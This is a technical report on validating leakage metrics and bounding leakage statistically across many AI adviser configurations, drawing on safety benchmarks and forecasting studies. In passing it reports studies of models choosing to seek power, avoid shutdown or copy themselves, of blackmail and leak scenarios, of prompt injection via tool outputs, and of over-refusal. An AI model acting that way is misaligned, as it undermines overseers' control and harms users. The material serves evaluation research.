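A metric that works for comparing versions of one base model can also mislead when used to compare different base models. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the outcomes, combines how well calibrated the probabilities are with how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Across chat models it correlated 0.96 with accuracy, whereas a measure of calibration error alone correlated 0.20. Ren, Basart and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single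 model but not for comparing models. A leakage score could likewise be adequate for comparing two versions of F on one base model but useless for comparing F across two base models.

### Why 18 models did not reveal a safety factor

If several safety tests reflected one underlying trait, researchers could extract a safety score from them in the same way that they extract a capability score from capability tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked for such a trait in 18 models from 2024–25. They used three benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether a model resists instructions hidden in a tool's output, and AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks.

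AgentHarm and R-Judge ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 per cent of harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Similarly, if a test counted only well-argued appeals to tradition as leakage, a damaged F could appear to have no leakage because it argues badly.

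In a principal component analysis of the three safety scores and two capability tests, the first component explained 48.7 per cent of the variance, or 40.8 per cent when the researchers used ranks. Even random data has a first component, so *Horn's parallel analysis* keeps only components larger than those that random data of the same size would produce. It kept none in the version with ranks. The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22, and Wang and colleagues concluded that they had no basis for inferring a single safety factor. Leakage metrics need to pass the same test before a developer averages them into one score.

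Small sets of models also produced patterns that disappeared in larger sets. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets had a correlation, positive or negative, of at least 0.5 in size.

The correlation with general capability depended as much on the scoring rule as on the test. On R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71, although it was calculated from the same answers. F1, the benchmark's official score, can also reward indiscriminate labelling. Labelling every record unsafe gave an F1 of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models with valid results.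 The same flaw can inflate a leakage detector's score. If half the variants leak and the detector flags all of them, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The developer therefore has to report how often the detector flags clean variants.

### What counts as agreement between metrics

Leakage and capability are *constructs*, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from test scores. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the scores reflect the construct. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) questions the construct validity of capability scores. An ordinary factor model of 19 reasoning tasks produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, and the language model's size alone explained almost half of the variation in that factor. The apparent general ability may therefore partly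 reflect model size.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence test scores along an S-shaped curve, with some measurement error. Under this model, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. However, a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split, so the curve seems to have caused it. The new model's advantage in predicting unseen tasks was not statistically significant. The main lesson here is to report model size beside any capability score, and to treat both capability and leakage scores as measurements with errors.

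Two kinds of evidence support construct validity. *Convergent validity* means different measures of one construct agree. *Discriminant validity* means they agree less with measures of other constructs. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

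The invented example below covers 60 variants of several base models. The developer measured leakage toward tradition (T) and care (C) in choices, free text and activations. Higher scores mean less leakage.

| | Choices, T | Choices, C | Text, T | Text, C | Activations, T | Activations, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, C | 0.20 | | | | | |
| Text, T | **0.60** | 0.15 | | | | |
| Text, C | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.45 | | | |
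| Activations, T | **0.25** | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.35 | | |
| Activations, C | 0.20 | **0.25** | 0.35 | **0.40** | 0.80 | |
| Capability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The bold figures are correlations between two methods of measuring the same kind of leakage, so they should be the highest. Choice and free-text scores agree fairly well for both values (0.60 and 0.55), and the two choice scores are nearly independent of each other (0.20). The activation readings fail this check because they correlate 0.80 with each other but at most 0.40 with the same leakage measured another way. They probably reflect something common to both directions, such as tone. The text scores correlate 0.50 with capability, so the developer should check whether the judge is rewarding fluent writing.

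### When a consistent metric is still wrong

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with ratings of their behavior. Contreras wrote 300 items about known habits of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across models.

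| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions bore little relation to that behavior. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them does not explain the gap. Verbosity was a partial exception, though its interval included zero. The questionnaire had passed the usual internal checks, with a reliability of at least 0.93 for every trait. A model's self-description can therefore be stable but wrong, which is a further reason not to rely on F's self-reports to determine whether it has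 leaked.

Even two closed formats that covered the same habits, statements that a model rated directly and scenarios with four options, ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). In the responsiveness row, self-report correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges but only 0.18 with people, so checking it against judges alone would have made it look more accurate. The difference was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.04), but Contreras treats it as suggestive because it rests on one test and 25 models. For free-text leakage scores, a sample of replies rated by people is the safer criterion.

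A metric should also outperform a simple alternative. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 language models filled in a workplace survey on behalf of real Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, and a statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82. For a leakage metric, the simple alternative is the capability score, and if that predicts leakage just as well, the developer doesn't need the metric.

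### Removing capability from a correlation

A *partial correlation* measures how closely two quantities agree after removing what a third can predict about each. Suppose a leakage metric $M$ correlates 0.60 across base models with an independent criterion $L$, such as human ratings of the advisers' choices. That looks encouraging, but the metric also correlates 0.80 with capability $K$, and the criterion correlates 0.70 with it. Then

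$$r_{ML\cdot K} = \frac{r_{ML} - r_{MK}\,r_{LK}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MK}^2)(1-r_{LK}^2)}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.51}} \approx 0.09.$$

Their shared link to capability would produce a correlation of 0.56 by itself, so almost nothing is left for the metric to explain.

The partial correlation of 0.09 is very uncertain when there are few models. With 18 independent models, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.55, so the metric could be worthless or quite informative. With 100 models, the interval would be −0.11 to 0.29. The estimate also depends heavily on its inputs, and would rise to 0.25 if the criterion's correlation with capability were 0.60 instead of 0.70.

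Wang and colleagues had this problem with real data. With 18 models, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. They found one that large, between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test (0.72 across 19 models). Because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, they resampled whole developers instead of single models, which gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence of convergent validity, not of a broader safety trait. None of the three benchmarks had a detectable link with success at ordinary tasks after the adjustment, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a substantial link.

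Adjusting for capability can also remove a real effect. If stronger models leak less because they understand F's specification better, even a perfect leakage metric will correlate with capability, and adjusting will discard part of what the metric correctly measured. Whether to adjust therefore depends on the question. A customer choosing an adviser cares about its total leakage, whatever the cause, so needs the unadjusted figure. A researcher who claims that a new training method separates configurations has to show an effect beyond what the base model's capability explains.

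The opposite error is to adjust for too little. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, which do not cover planning or tool use. If leakage depends on an ability that the capability score omits, the partial correlation will still partly reflect that ability.

### Telling damage from a specific effect

Comparing variants of one base model avoids most of these difficulties, but the developer then has to distinguish leakage from damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour on two Gemma-2 models, targeting 500 concepts rather than values. It measured how clearly each concept appeared in the replies, as well as side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and other properties.

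Stronger steering generally increased both the expression of the concept and the side effects. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects on average. A developer who compares a weakly prompted F with a strongly steered T may therefore be measuring a difference in side effects.

Some weak vectors improved other abilities instead. To test whether these gains were specific to the vectors' direction, Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors on the smaller model and ran the knowledge test again. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that they depended on the direction of steering and would not have come from just any small disturbance.

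The developer can apply the same idea to a leakage score. Let $s(c)$ be F's score on care with its vector at strength $c$, and $s(-c)$ the score with the vector reversed. Then

$$\text{specific} = \frac{s(c)-s(-c)}{2}, \qquad \text{general} = \frac{s(c)+s(-c)}{2}-s(0).$$

If the base model scores 0.50 on care, F's vector raises the score to 0.58, and the reversed vector lowers it to 0.46, then the specific part is 0.06 (half the gap between the two steered scores) and the general part is 0.02 (their average minus the base score). This split assumes that both directions damage the model equally, which the developer can check by comparing the fluency of the replies. The researchers tested reversal only for knowledge and on one model. The method does not work for system prompts, because a prompt has no exact opposite.

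A random vector is a poor substitute for a damaged control because it may do too little damage. Yang and colleagues made one by shuffling the labels of the examples before averaging. On the smaller model, it lowered fluency by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the ordinary difference vector lowered it by 0.26. Comparing F's vector with a random one would show that F's vector has an effect, but not whether the effect is leakage or damage. Matching the control on fluency alone isn't enough either, because the methods ranked differently on different side effects, and wrongful refusals on the larger model were almost unrelated to most other kinds of damage.

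### Four tests for a leakage metric

A developer should put a metric through these tests before relying on it.

1. Plant leakage of known size. Replacing 10 per cent of F's answers with T's, as misrouting would, should raise its tradition score from 0.15 to 0.215. The metric should recover that rise of 0.065, give larger readings for larger doses, and stay near zero for clean copies of F. Swapping replies is too easy a test for activation metrics, because some of the activations then come from T itself. For those, the developer can mix T's examples into F's training data in several proportions and have people rate how much F's choices change.
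2. Compare the variant with an equally damaged control. The developer can steer a neutral model toward an unrelated subject, such as gardening, until its fluency, relevance and accuracy have fallen as far as the variant's. Accuracy alone won't do, since decisions can change while accuracy stays the same. In the example of the damaged C, a base model that also picked at random on 40 per cent of the items would score 0.38 on tradition. C's 0.41 is then only 0.03 higher, and dividing by the 60 per cent of items that C still answers properly gives back the original 0.05.
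3. Match capability when comparing base models. This leaves plenty to compare. Among the more capable models that Wang and colleagues tested, the score for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 1.00.
4. Repeat the test on new base models, preferably from other developers, without changing any thresholds. The correlation between capability and that same avoidance score was −0.44 across the first 21 models and −0.16 across 40, although the difference could be chance.

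The next table applies this standard to the metrics in use. "Untested" means the studies behind a metric did not check it against both planted leakage of known size and an equally damaged control.

| Metric family | How capability or damage can mislead it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Value scores from choices | Guessing moves scores toward chance | Best starting point within one base model; untested |
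| Judged free text, including net steering effects | Judges may respond to length or fluency | Usable if people check the judge; untested |
| Decision changes, KL divergence and entanglement | Damage raises all of them | Measures of drift, not of leakage; untested as leakage metrics |
| Classifier accuracy | Garbled text is easy to recognise | Measures separability only; untested |
| Readings along trait directions | Damage or tone can move the activations | Supporting evidence: readings followed trait changes after fine-tuning; untested against damage |
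| CKA and weight overlap | Shared architecture and training raise similarity | Not usable alone: inconsistent at predicting merges; untested for values |
| Searches for cues | Stronger models may follow more requests | Informative only beside a matched control; untested |
| Brief fine-tuning on suspected behaviour | A capable model may learn anything faster | Closest to passing: it separated planted misbehaviour from controls, but not by size and not for values |
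| Self-report | Training shapes how models describe themselves | Reject: it failed against behaviour in 25 models |

Choice scores come first partly because they are the easiest to test. The developer can calculate exactly how a planted dose or a given amount of guessing should change them, but has to run an experiment to measure the effect on a judge's rating or an activation reading.

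## Statistical guarantees across thousands of configurations

Choice items are also the easiest basis for a guarantee, because each answer either leaks or does not. The developer can count a leak whenever F picks the traditional option, the baseline does not, and F's specification does not call for the change. If F leaks on a share $p$ of all such items, the chance of seeing no leaks on $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. For a leakage rate of 1 per cent, this chance falls below 5 per cent when

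$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1.$$

If F answers 299 items without a leak, its leakage toward T is below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The confidence level describes the method, under which a variant that leaks on at least 1 per cent of items would pass at most one time in 20.

Usama and Qadir measured a noise floor of 0.71 per cent on Qwen, or about two changed decisions in 299, so noise alone could produce apparent leaks in an otherwise clean run. The developer needs either software that fixes the order of floating-point additions or a bound that allows for a few leaks.

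### Promises about 999,000 pairs

With 1,000 configurations there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs, because leakage from F toward T and from T toward F need separate tests. If 10,000 of these pairs leaked on exactly 1 per cent of items, about 500 would pass a 299-item test by luck. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the 5 per cent risk among all the tests. Each pair then needs

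$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/999{,}000)}{\ln 0.99} = 1{,}672.6,$$

or 1,673 leak-free items, about 1.67 billion in all. The chance that even one pair passes wrongly is then at most 5 per cent, however the tests depend on one another.

The number of pairs increases the total number of items far more than the correction does. The correction raises the items needed per pair less than sixfold, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Without any correction, 299 items per pair would still add up to 299 million across all pairs.

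The developer can use fewer items by bounding only each configuration's average leakage. For every item that F answers, the developer draws one of the other 999 configurations at random and uses a question from its test set. This requires only 1,000 bounds, so each configuration needs 986 leak-free items. But if F leaks toward T on every item from T's test set and toward no other configuration, this adds only 1/999, or 0.1 per cent, to F's average. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 986 draws picks T and the test misses the leak completely.

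| Claim at the 5 per cent level | Items needed if none leaks | What the claim still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair leaks on less than 1% of items | 1.67 billion | Rarer leaks in any pair |
| Every configuration's average is below 1% | 986,000 | Nine siblings per configuration toward which it always leaks |
| The average over all pairs is below 1% | 299 | Nine configurations that always leak toward everyone |
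| At most 5% of flagged pairs are false alarms, on average | Depends on the leaks | Any number of leaks among unflagged pairs |
| At most 5% of cleared pairs leak on 1% of items or more, on average | 299 million | Nearly 50,000 leaking pairs, if all 999,000 are cleared |

The third claim describes a random pair. That may be enough for a researcher comparing two training methods, but it is of little use to a customer who has bought one particular adviser.

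The last two rows both use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Ong and colleagues applied it in the usual way, to limit false alarms among the side effects they flagged. To clear pairs instead, the developer assumes that each pair leaks on at least 1 per cent of items, then clears the pairs whose results contradict that assumption. The procedure requires that the tests be independent or tend to err in the same direction. They are unlikely to be independent because they share items and weights. A stricter version works under any dependence between tests, but for 999,000 tests it divides the threshold by about 14.4, which raises the requirement from 299 items per pair to 564.

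Pooling similar configurations reduces the number of test items further. If the developer sorts the 1,000 configurations into 50 families of 20 by their written specifications, there are 2,500 ordered combinations of families, counting each family with itself. Bounding the average leakage of each combination below 1 per cent would take 1,077 leak-free items, or about 2.7 million in total. To conclude anything about a single pair, however, the developer must assume that the members of a family leak alike, because one pair that always leaks adds only 0.25 percentage points to the average of the 400 pairs between two families. The dominant pattern in the matrix of 67 behaviours gives some reason to hope that related configurations have related side effects, but pooling would hide an unusual configuration. The developer must also form the families before seeing any results, since they could otherwise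 be chosen in a way that hides a leaking pair.

### When some items leak, and when none do

A test that allows no leaks rejects many acceptable pairs. A pair with a true leak rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, has a 19 per cent chance of showing no leaks in 1,673 items. Ren and colleagues allowed up to 5 per cent of their held-out scenarios to shift, and all five models still failed with stated neutrality.

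The *Clopper–Pearson bound* handles any number of leaks. After $x$ leaks in $n$ items, the upper bound $u$ is the rate at which so few leaks would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} u^k (1-u)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

With no leaks, this method gives the same bound as the earlier calculation. To keep the bound below 1 per cent, the developer needs 473 items if one leaks, 628 if two do and 773 if three do. A two-sided interval, which also gives a lower bound, allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side, so 299 items with no leaks give an upper bound of 1.23 per cent. The method assumes that the items are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and that the developer chose the number of items in advance. A developer who sees one leak in 299 items and then continues to 473 violates the last assumption.

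A clean result does not prove that leakage is absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1 per cent chance of giving no harmful replies in a 313-prompt safety test. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes more than 2,995 prompts, while the largest test suite it reviews has 2,100.

Finding no leaks in either of two variants also doesn't show which one leaks less. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a base model and a fine-tuned one that typically both show no failures in 2,000 samples, so the samples don't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. If neither F nor its baseline leaks in 2,000 answers, the upper bound on each one's leak rate is 0.15 per cent, and F could still leak many times as often as the baseline.

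Tests for a difference between two sets of replies have the same limitation. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) asked GPT-4 a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role, then tested whether the meaning of its replies had shifted. The shift was statistically significant when GPT-4 played a conference reviewer (effect size 0.28) but not when it played a child (effect size 0.27). As Rauba and colleagues point out, a non-significant result means that their similarity measure detected no shift, and the replies may still differ.

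### A bound that permits continuous monitoring

Developers usually want to check the results as they arrive and stop sampling as soon as the bound is low enough. With Clopper–Pearson, each check is another chance for the bound to be low by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2 per cent limit and recomputed the bound after every five samples. This procedure wrongly certified 33 per cent of the updates instead of the intended 5 per cent.

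For their declared change envelopes they use a *Beta-mixture bound*, which works like a bet against a suspected leakage rate $p$. After $t$ items with $S$ leaks, the value of the bet is

$$M_t(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^{S}(1-q)^{t-S}\,dq}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}} = \frac{B(1+S,\,1+t-S)}{p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The numerator is the probability of the observed results averaged over all possible rates $q$, and the denominator is their probability if the rate is $p$. The bet starts at 1 and grows when $p$ explains the results badly.

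If $p$ is the true rate, the bet is fair, meaning that its expected value after the next item equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. By *Ville's inequality*, a fair bet that starts at 1 and cannot go negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore rule out every rate whose bet has reached 20, and the highest remaining rate is the upper bound. The 1 in 20 limit applies to the entire sequence of items, so the developer can check the bound after every item and stop at any time.

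With no leaks, the formula becomes $M_t(p) = 1/\big((t+1)(1-p)^t\big)$. For a rate of 2 per cent, it first reaches 20 at item 451. A test with a fixed sample size would need only 149 items, so being able to stop at any time triples the number required. Much of the increase comes from bounding every possible rate at once. If the developer fixes the limit in advance, Usama and Qadir's one-sided sequential test needs 172 clean items. When the true rate was half the limit in their simulations, the mixture needed a median of 2,340 items and the one-sided test 1,070. When the true rate equalled the limit, the mixture wrongly certified 0.05 per cent of updates and the one-sided test 3.3 per cent.

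Both methods still require independent items from one distribution and a variant that stays the same throughout, so a developer who adjusts F's prompt halfway through has to start again.

### Forecasting leaks too rare to observe

A service may handle millions of conversations, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the worst cases in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.001 will almost certainly look harmless in a single sampled reply, but the probability shows how close the query is to producing the behaviour.

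They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a straight line. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger $n$.

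For example, suppose one message in 100 gives F a probability of at least 0.001 of siding with tradition, and one in 1,000 gives it a probability of at least 0.01. Between the two, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the line continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in messages, to 3.07 and then 2.05. One message in 10,000 would then give a probability of at least 0.046, and one in 100,000 at least 0.13.

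Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one.

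Another of their experiments comes closer to a catalogue of value configurations. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had produced a probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Forecasts of how many system prompts would exceed 0.5 were off by about a factor of 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

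These forecasts have no guaranteed error rate. They depend on ten data points, which could differ considerably in another test set, and the small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The experiments by Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew test and deployment queries from the same source. A developer with 1,000 configurations could treat each of the 999,000 ordered pairs as a query, measure 1,000 random pairs and forecast the worst of all the pairs, but this would be about as large as the largest extrapolation in those experiments.

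*Importance sampling* estimates rare behaviour without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model toward unsafe replies, samples from the steered version and corrects for the steering. If the steered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a reply. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. A developer could similarly sample from F while steering it toward tradition to estimate how often F argues from tradition on a particular question without steering.

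### Guarantees for a family of prompts and for one prompt

A bound on F's leakage holds only for the distribution from which the items were sampled, so the developer has to define that distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a programming language for doing so. The user describes possible situations as a graph, and the program samples parts of it at random and turns them into independent prompts. For conversations, each node might be a question linked to related questions, so a random path through the graph becomes a coherent series of turns. The program then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval from the replies.

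Chaudhary and colleagues found, with 95 per cent confidence, that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under one set of adversarial prompts. For the advisers, the graph's nodes could be family events, obligations and opportunities, and linking "bakery" to "job abroad" would produce the woman's question. An outsider could inspect the program to see what the guarantee covers. But if the graph leaves out religious festivals, the guarantee doesn't cover F's advice on them.

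Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate a lower bound on the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful reply. They treat all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. An algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of those that do. The sum cannot exceed the true probability because it includes only some of the harmful replies. This bound is certain if the classifier labels replies correctly, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound can be wrong 5 per cent of the time.

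When asked for the ingredients of an explosive, Llama 3.2 3B gave no harmful replies within a budget of 1,000 tokens of ordinary sampling, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from 0 to about 0.05. With the same budget, the tree search established a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. A lower bound above zero can prove that a variant can leak, but a lower bound of zero does not rule out leakage.

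The method also assumes that once a reply has become harmful, nothing later can make it harmless. This assumption works for dangerous instructions but poorly for values. A reply from F might begin by praising four generations of bakers and then advise the woman to follow her own wishes. The developer would therefore have to judge complete replies, which makes the search much longer.

### What voids a guarantee

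Real users may ask different questions from those in the test. If no kind of question is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, the share of inputs that leak is at most $w$ times the share in the test. For example, a bound of 1 per cent becomes 5 per cent if questions about religious duty are up to five times as common. If users ask something that the test never included, there is no bound. Someone searching for a cue chooses messages because they work, so no distribution of ordinary questions covers that case. The developer has to report the search and its budget separately.

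Correlated items weaken a guarantee in a way that is not visible in the results. If 300 items cover only 30 situations, the upper bound on the leak rate after a run with no leaks could be 9.5 per cent instead of 1. To allow for correlation, Ren and colleagues resampled whole families of related items. This does not help when there are no leaks, because every resample also contains none, so the developer has to count situations instead of items. Sampling several replies to one prompt shows only whether a single reply was typical. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 replies on 92.5 per cent of prompts.

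With open-ended replies, the judge's mistakes also change the number of items needed. If the judge misses a fifth of leaks and raises no false alarms, one pair needs 373 clean items instead of 299. False alarms are worse for a test that allows no leaks. If the judge wrongly flags one clean reply in 200, a pair that never leaks has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing a test of 1,673 items. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both error rates from a small set of replies with reliable labels, then adjusts the pass mark to account for those rates and the uncertainty in the estimates.

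Reusing a test after seeing its results also weakens the guarantee. Suppose that in each of three rounds the developer makes four versions of F, tests them on the same items, and keeps the one that leaks least as the starting point for the next round. There are 64 possible final versions, and the chosen one may have scored best by luck. If the developer used the results only to choose between versions, dividing the 5 per cent risk by 64 restores the guarantee, but raises the number of items needed from 299 to 712. If the developer also read the failed items and rewrote F's prompt to fix them, the final version must be tested on new items.

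Changing the base model voids every guarantee, because each variant becomes a different model. The developer can still bound leakage by comparing each variant before and after the change. If F leaked on at most 1 per cent of items and the update changes at most 2 per cent of its choices, F now leaks on at most 3 per cent, measured against the original baseline. This bound grows with each update and soon becomes useless. Usama and Qadir note that at 5 per cent per update, it reaches 100 per cent after 20 updates. Retesting directly is usually better. After four anchored updates to Qwen, the separate bounds summed to 12.0 per cent, while a direct comparison with the original model gave a bound of 5.2 per cent.

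### An audit of 1,000 configurations

A developer could combine these methods in a staged audit of choice items, starting with a pilot of 20 configurations with 500 items each. None of Usama and Qadir's plain adapters passed even a 5 per cent limit, so the developer may well find in the pilot that the training method needs fixing before a full audit is worthwhile.

If the pilot goes well, the developer writes 1,500 new items for each configuration, divides them into three sealed sets of 500 and has the baseline answer them all. Different variants can answer the same items, because the Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests are dependent.

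The second stage bounds every configuration's average leakage. The developer gives each configuration exactly two items from the first set of each of the other 999, or 1,998 in all, instead of drawing the other configurations at random. This detects any pair that leaks on every item. The Clopper–Pearson bound remains valid because this balancing makes a misleadingly low count less likely. A configuration passes if it leaks on at most four items. It passes about 95 per cent of the time if its true average is 0.1 per cent, and about 63 per cent of the time if its true average is 0.2 per cent.

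The third stage tests up to 10,000 pairs, using the second set of items. Before the audit, the developer lists, for each configuration, the eight siblings that seem most likely to cause leakage, such as neighbours on Schwartz's circle or configurations with the same teacher. The other 2,000 places go to pairs that leaked in the second stage. The one-sided sequential test then checks whether each pair leaks on less than 5 per cent of items. A clean pair passes after at most 270 items, and a pair that hasn't passed after 500 fails.

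Configurations that fail are repaired, and both tests are run on them again with the third set of items. This works if each configuration has its own prompt or adapter. If they share trained weights, repairing one changes them all, and the audit has to start again.

| Stage | Answers, at most | Share of the 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, including the baseline's answers | 20,000 | None |
| Baseline answers to the sealed items | 1,500,000 | None |
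| Average leakage of 1,000 configurations | 1,998,000 | 2 points |
| Close tests of 10,000 pairs | 5,000,000 | 2 points |
| Retests of up to 50 repaired configurations | 349,900 | 1 point |
| Forecast from 1,000 random pairs, 100 items each | 100,000 | None |
| Total | 8,967,900 | 5 points |

The total is about 0.5% of the 1.67 billion items needed to guarantee every pair. Because each answer is a single option letter, writing 1.5 million varied items may well cost more than running them.

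The audit uses fewer items because 989,000 of the pairs get only two each. A pair that leaks on 30 per cent of items has a 49 per cent chance of showing no leakage in two, and only the bound on its configuration's average limits how much leakage the audit can miss. The forecast gives some idea of how much the worst such pair might leak. The audit also covers only choices. In open-ended chat, the noise floor is too high for these limits, and Usama and Qadir leave open how to certify how far a variant exceeds it.
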